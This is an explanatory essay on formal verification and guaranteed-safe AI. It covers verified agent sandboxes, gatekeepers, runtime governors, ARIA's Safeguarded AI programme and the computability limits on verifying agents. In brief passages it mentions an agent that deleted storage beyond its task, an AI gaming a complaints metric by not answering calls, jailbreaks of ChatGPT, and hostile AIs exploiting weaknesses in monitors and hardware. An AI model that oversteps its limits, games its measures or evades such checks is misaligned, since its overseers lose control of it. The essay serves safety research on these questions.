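Much of a language-model agent is ordinary software, including the loop that runs its tool calls, the monitor that checks them and the sandbox that confines them. Proofs that take little effort to produce could therefore strengthen guarantees that now rest on assumptions. Tether's proofs, for instance, assume that its translation of system calls is correct, which its developers tested but did not prove. Some of the bugs in the Claude Agent SDK were race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the order of events, as was the error that stopped Remote Agent. In 1997, models for finding such errors took weeks to build by hand.

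Proofs can also restrain coding agents while they work. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a data compression program written in Lean. Its central requirement is that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original:

decompress(compress(x)) = x

AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and each change had to pass the proof again. In one benchmark, the program compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version written in Rust, though other programs were faster. A similar requirement would have prevented the agent that sped up the database from dropping the storage. Rechecking a proof after each change is also much easier than repeating months of road tests or a spacecraft team's simulations.

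A program that leaves every file uncompressed would still meet the requirement, so benchmarks have to measure file size and speed. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) combines proofs and tests more systematically. It treats the coding agent as an unreliable producer of security software and puts the code through four kinds of check: proofs, tests with known answers, trials with other people's programs, and measurements of whether running time could reveal secrets. The tests are meant to catch faults that the proofs don't cover.

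None of this makes the language model's own choices provable. Network verifiers can handle the small networks built for ACAS Xu, which have a few hundred units each, but leading language models have many billions of parameters. Even with a faster verifier, nobody has a formula that defines a sensible reply to a customer or a payment the user would have wanted. An agent could still pay the wrong person even if an engineer proved that the software running its neural network never crashes.

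This is less of a problem for a coding agent, because it produces a program that others can verify before anyone runs it. An agent that makes payments or deletes files acts on the world directly, and for now a proof can cover only the software that limits what the agent can do.

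## Proposals for guaranteed safe AI and the limits of proof

Some researchers want to guarantee what an AI system does to the world, as well as prove that its software works. They want this guarantee to hold even if the system is more capable than the people who built it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of sufficiently powerful systems should have to provide such a guarantee, as makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, has committed £59 million to a programme with this aim. Dalrymple was the programme's first director.

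Dalrymple and colleagues do not think testing can provide enough confidence in an AI system's safety. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The bridge comparison supports theory more than it supports proof, because engineers estimate the loads on a bridge and add a safety margin.

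### Three parts and a gatekeeper

A guaranteed safe AI system needs three things besides the AI itself:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world and how uncertain those effects are.
- A safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects.
- A verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

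The theorem again has the form "if φ then ψ", but φ now has to describe everything outside the AI that affects safety. The AI itself does not have to be interpretable, because the verifier must approve each output before it takes effect. ARIA calls this arrangement a gatekeeper.

For example, an AI might decide which power stations a small electricity grid will run over the next hour. According to the world model, demand will be between 950 and 1,050 megawatts, wind farms will supply between 100 and 200 megawatts, and at most one power station will fail, removing no more than 150 megawatts of supply. The specification requires that supply can always meet demand.

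1. The AI proposes to run power stations with a total capacity of 1,050 megawatts.
2. The verifier calculates the worst case. One station fails and the wind is weak, so supply is 1,050 − 150 + 100 = 1,000 megawatts, while demand is 1,050. It rejects the plan and returns this case as a counterexample.
3. The AI adds a station of 50 megawatts. The worst case is now exactly enough, and the verifier approves the plan.
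4. While the plan runs, a monitor compares measurements with the world model. If the wind farms' output drops to 80 megawatts, the model is wrong, and a simpler backup controller takes over.

The last step is necessary because operators cannot just switch off a power grid or a car on a motorway. The backup controller needs its own guarantee, based on weaker assumptions than the guarantee that just failed.

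### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0 to 5 | 0: none. 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | 2: machine-learned causal models that people can test. 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to agree with the laws of physics. 5: no model, because the proof covers every possible world |
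| Specification, 0 to 7 | 0: none. 1: the intuitions of human judges. 2: plain language that an AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties. 4: logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts. 5: AI-written rules whose parts people have audited | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties. 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier, 0 to 10 | 0: none. 1 to 5: increasingly thorough tests | 6 and 7: searches that would cover every case if they ran forever | 8: a search that reports how much it has not covered. 9: a proved limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

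They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. The proof of safe regions for the aircraft system ACAS X would be at level 9 on this scale, but its specification would be only at level 3, since it covers only near-collisions. A high verifier score also cannot make up for a false world model. For example, the ACAS X proof assumes that the other aircraft flies straight, so its guarantee may not hold if the aircraft doesn't.

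### The claim that only proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They expect AGI to eventually surpass the best human experts.

In their design, computer chips run a program only if it carries a proof that it meets agreed requirements. Drones and DNA synthesis machines have similar locks. If a terrorist tried to spread a virus, the design software would not produce it, the synthesis machine would not make its DNA, and the drone would not take off to release it.

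Most of the permitted programs would be ordinary code rather than neural networks. A network would learn a method during training, and other AI tools would extract that method as code that a verifier can analyse. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which a tool turned a network that adds numbers into Python code. The team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, but nobody has extracted and verified code in this way from a leading language model.

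Their argument that no other path will do has four steps:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
2. A computer has a finite number of states.
3. If there is no proof that a computer is safe, there must therefore be some way to make it unsafe.
4. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a hostile one will use it.

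This is a good reason to want proofs for systems that face a clever attacker. But a proof can exist without anyone having found it, so a system without a known proof may still be safe. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, but reply that without a known proof, people would be relying on evidence that an AI could manipulate. Step 3 also concerns a mathematical description of the computer, and attackers can exploit what that description leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that provably detects tampering, but they list this as an unsolved problem.

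### Why no verifier can judge every agent

Suppose someone had a general verifier. Given the code of any agent, it would always answer correctly whether that agent will ever take a forbidden action, such as deleting a certain database. Now take any program M and build an agent around it that does the following on each turn:

1. Carry out the next step of M in a simulation that cannot touch the database.
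2. If M has not finished, wait.
3. If M has finished, delete the database.

This agent deletes the database if, and only if, M eventually stops. The verifier's answer about the agent would therefore reveal whether M stops. Because M could be any program, the verifier would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that.

Turing's result has a short proof. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a program stops. Write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist, and neither can the general verifier.

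Even a short program M can be hard to judge. Suppose M searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. To decide whether this agent is safe, the verifier would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists.

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) proves a more general version using Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to other questions about what programs do. This version applies to any rules of behaviour that forbid something but always leave the agent a permitted action.

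These results are about computers with unlimited memory. On a real computer, a verifier could in principle run an agent until it stopped or repeated a state. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so the finite number of states in Tegmark and Omohundro's second step is of little practical help.

### Choosing the agent or checking its actions

The theorem rules out a verifier that gives the right answer for every agent. It allows a verifier that sometimes answers "not proved", and designers can then restrict themselves to agents that pass. Such a verifier would reject the agent built around M, but nobody needs that agent. Jilk agrees that people can prove particular agents safe, and gives the trivial example of an agent that never acts.

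Jilk objects to the work involved. Developers would need a new proof after every change to the code, and a proof about an agent that learns must cover everything it might learn. AI-written proofs have since made the need for new proofs much less of a problem for ordinary software, but covering everything a large neural network might learn is still a problem.

The other way to avoid the problem is to check each action rather than the whole agent, using a runtime monitor that Jilk calls a "deontological governor". The governor does not have to determine whether M will ever stop. It lets the agent wait, and blocks the deletion if the agent attempts it. Shields and the gatekeeper work this way too.

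A governor must use rules that a program can always apply, and it must prevent the agent from tampering with it. Agents that create other agents pose a difficulty, because a rule permitting only safe successors would require the governor to judge arbitrary programs, which is the original problem. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to have the same governor. This limits the possible successors, and Jilk is unsure whether a program can always recognise that an action installs the governor properly.

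Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* similarly reports that even simplified forms of an AI checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large instance quickly. SMT solvers routinely handle many problems that are at least as hard in the worst case, so NP-completeness alone does not make such checks impractical.

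Jilk's more serious objection is that governors apply rules about actions, whereas people care about consequences, which neither the agent nor its designers can predict reliably. This objection is about the world model and does not depend on computability.

### Biology and missing data

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounted for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of that risk.

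Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, an AI that approves a DNA sequence for manufacture only if the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Dickson argues that precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

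Even a perfect simulator would need data on the state of the body at the start. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the laws of physics alone do not determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from data and to allow generously for what remains unknown.

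A better reply is to ask a narrower question. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a comment on Dickson's essay complains that the essay attacks the harder version instead. The requirement might be

□ (order contains 50 consecutive letters of a listed pathogen → machine refuses)

This is a statement about matching text, so proving it requires no model of the human body, but it also covers less. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so an attacker could avoid a match by changing the letters without changing the protein. Designers could close that gap by comparing proteins instead, but a pathogen on nobody's list would still get through.

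Dickson also asks how the owner of such a machine could know that it is the one described in the proof and that its chips haven't been altered. This would be even harder for the user of a chatbot on a distant server. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems will need intensive, continuous inspection. Secure chips that certify which program they are running could replace some of these inspections, but someone would still have to check the chips.

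### People and society

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a precise model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI. They suggest that the world model should include a set of things people might do, rather than predict what they will do, and that the verifier should check the specification for every one. This works well for a computer that must not let anyone in without a password, because the requirement can hold whatever people try, but it works badly for a car among unpredictable drivers.

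Formal verification is of little use against misinformation. Dickson asks what a world model would need to contain to show that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone. The reader might post the answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two general replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. One is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is true, but it does not show that anyone can write a model accurate enough to support a strong guarantee.

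Their other reply is that an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough for them to work, in which case an adequate model must be possible. But the AI's knowledge may be spread through a neural network in a form that no verifier can use. The verifier's task is also larger than an attacker's, because its model has to be right about every plan it approves, while an attacker needs only one plan that works.

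The objection is much weaker when the environment is an engineered system. Engineers designed the power grid, for example, and they know its components and measure its state continuously. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a model of the environment can be far simpler than the agent, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays it well.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but saw little sign that it would soon help with modelling and specification. Two years later, AI agents write proofs on a very large scale. But the big projects of 2026 were about software, so they are no evidence that AI can now model a human body or an election. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similar position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, liking formal verification but finding that many papers overstate what it can do.

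### Harms that resist definition

Suppose a company wants to guarantee that its chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The company could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

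A measurable substitute for a goal may fail when an AI optimises for it. The number of complaints is normally a good measure of power cuts, but if an AI that manages the grid also runs the complaints phone line, it can reduce that number by not answering. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer several partial remedies. Designers can specify limited properties, such as a ban on certain commands, or make the rules stricter than safety requires. They can also write specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by going further, unlike the cleaning robot, whose score had no upper limit.

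Another remedy is to compare the AI with doing nothing. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, mentions limits on the probability of harm relative to a case in which the system does not act. In symbols, this might be

P(harm if the plan runs) ≤ P(harm if nothing is done) + δ

where δ is a small extra risk that people are willing to accept. This avoids the impossible demand that a hospital or a grid be free of risk. It still needs a definition of harm, and someone has to choose δ. ARIA funded six teams, with backgrounds that include economics, law and philosophy, to study how specifications can reflect what the affected people want.

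### Guarantees that weaken with time

A world model that is accurate today can be wrong next year. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to sharing the road. Dalrymple and colleagues think designers should assume conditions will change, because powerful AI will itself create new situations.

They suggest including the model's unreliability in the guarantee. Suppose the chance that the model goes wrong at any step, if it has been right so far, is at most ε. A plan that the verifier has proved safe in the model is then safe in the real world for n steps with a probability of at least

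(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step in the power grid example is an hour and ε is 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for one day is 0.9999²⁴, or about 99.8 per cent. For a year of 8,760 hours, it is about 42 per cent. To get 99 per cent for a year, ε has to be about one in a million. The true chance of staying safe may be much higher, because the formula treats every error in the model as a failure.

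This is an honest way to state a guarantee, but the operators have to know ε. They can estimate it from past data, but by the rule of three they would need 3 million hours without an error, or about 340 years, to show with 95 per cent confidence that ε is below one in a million. Combining data from many grids would take less time, if the grids were similar enough.

In practice they would rely more on the monitor and the backup controller. Approval could also expire after an hour or a day, so the verifier would have to check the next plan against an updated model. These measures suit a grid, where sensors soon detect that the wind has dropped and reserve power can make up the difference. They do not suit the release of a virus, because nobody can reverse it after a monitor notices that the model was wrong.

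### What ARIA has funded and changed

ARIA's programme started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through gatekeepers. The programme had three strands: tools for writing models and checking proofs, AI systems trained to use those tools, and applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding under the applications strand.

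In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second strand shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI had improved faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary skills without special funding. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this strand to the tools. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the existing projects continued. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

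The programme's aim also changed. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It started with cybersecurity, because AI has made attacks easier. There is also a good precedent. In an American military research programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. In 2025 Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

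*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a £20 million call for such projects, which run in eight-week sprints so that teams can keep raising their goals as AI improves. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that by December 2026 the programme was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

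Work on physical systems is at an earlier stage. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now developing AI tools with industrial partners. ARIA still lists grid balancing as a possible demonstration, but its programme page describes no AI that runs a grid or a supply chain under a proved guarantee.

Ammann doubts that anyone can write a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. The programme is therefore also studying certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easier to check. In a simplified example, let x be the difference between the grid's frequency and its target. Each second, a neural network adds a correction u, so the next difference is x + u. If a network verifier can show that u always lies between −0.5x and −1.5x, the new difference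 is at most half the size of the old one. The size of x is the certificate. Because it at least halves every second, a deviation of 0.4 hertz shrinks to 0.05 hertz or less within three seconds, and nobody has to simulate the grid to know this. For a real grid, x would be a long list of quantities, and a second neural network would learn the function that has to keep falling.

ARIA's changes moved most of the new money to software, where the world model is easiest to write and Dickson's objections are weakest. ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress and to politics, so they are not evidence that guarantees for physical systems are impossible.

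### Formal verification in the Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists research priorities agreed on by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. It divides the field into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control after deployment, and the resilience of society. Formal verification is a small part of the second area. It comes under "quantitative verification", alongside red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and research into how AI models work internally.

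Casper and Mindermann write that quantitative methods could one day provide assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but are not yet common or practical for the most advanced AI. Current methods cannot give strong assurance about how such systems will behave. They name code written by AI, the software around an AI model, and the measures that contain the model as suitable targets. The proofs of 2026 also succeeded in these areas.

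Advocates of formal proof helped reach this modest assessment. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who sat on the steering committee, also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. That paper itself recommends a portfolio of methods that includes testing.

The priorities listed for AI agents in the economy include isolated environments, more realistic benchmarks, defences against hidden instructions, monitoring during use and ways to identify agents. Formal verification is not among them, although it could strengthen several, as it has for sandboxes and monitors. Casper and Mindermann say that nearly all advanced AI systems are monitored, but that monitoring is imperfect and open to attack.

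They include, under control, a proposal by Bengio and colleagues that resembles the gatekeeper. A separate AI with no goals of its own would estimate the probability that an agent's next action violates any plausible reading of the safety rules, and would block the action if the risk was too high. People would not have to agree on one exact specification. But the estimate would come from a learned model of the world, so the result would be a guarantee only if someone proved a limit on the estimate's errors.
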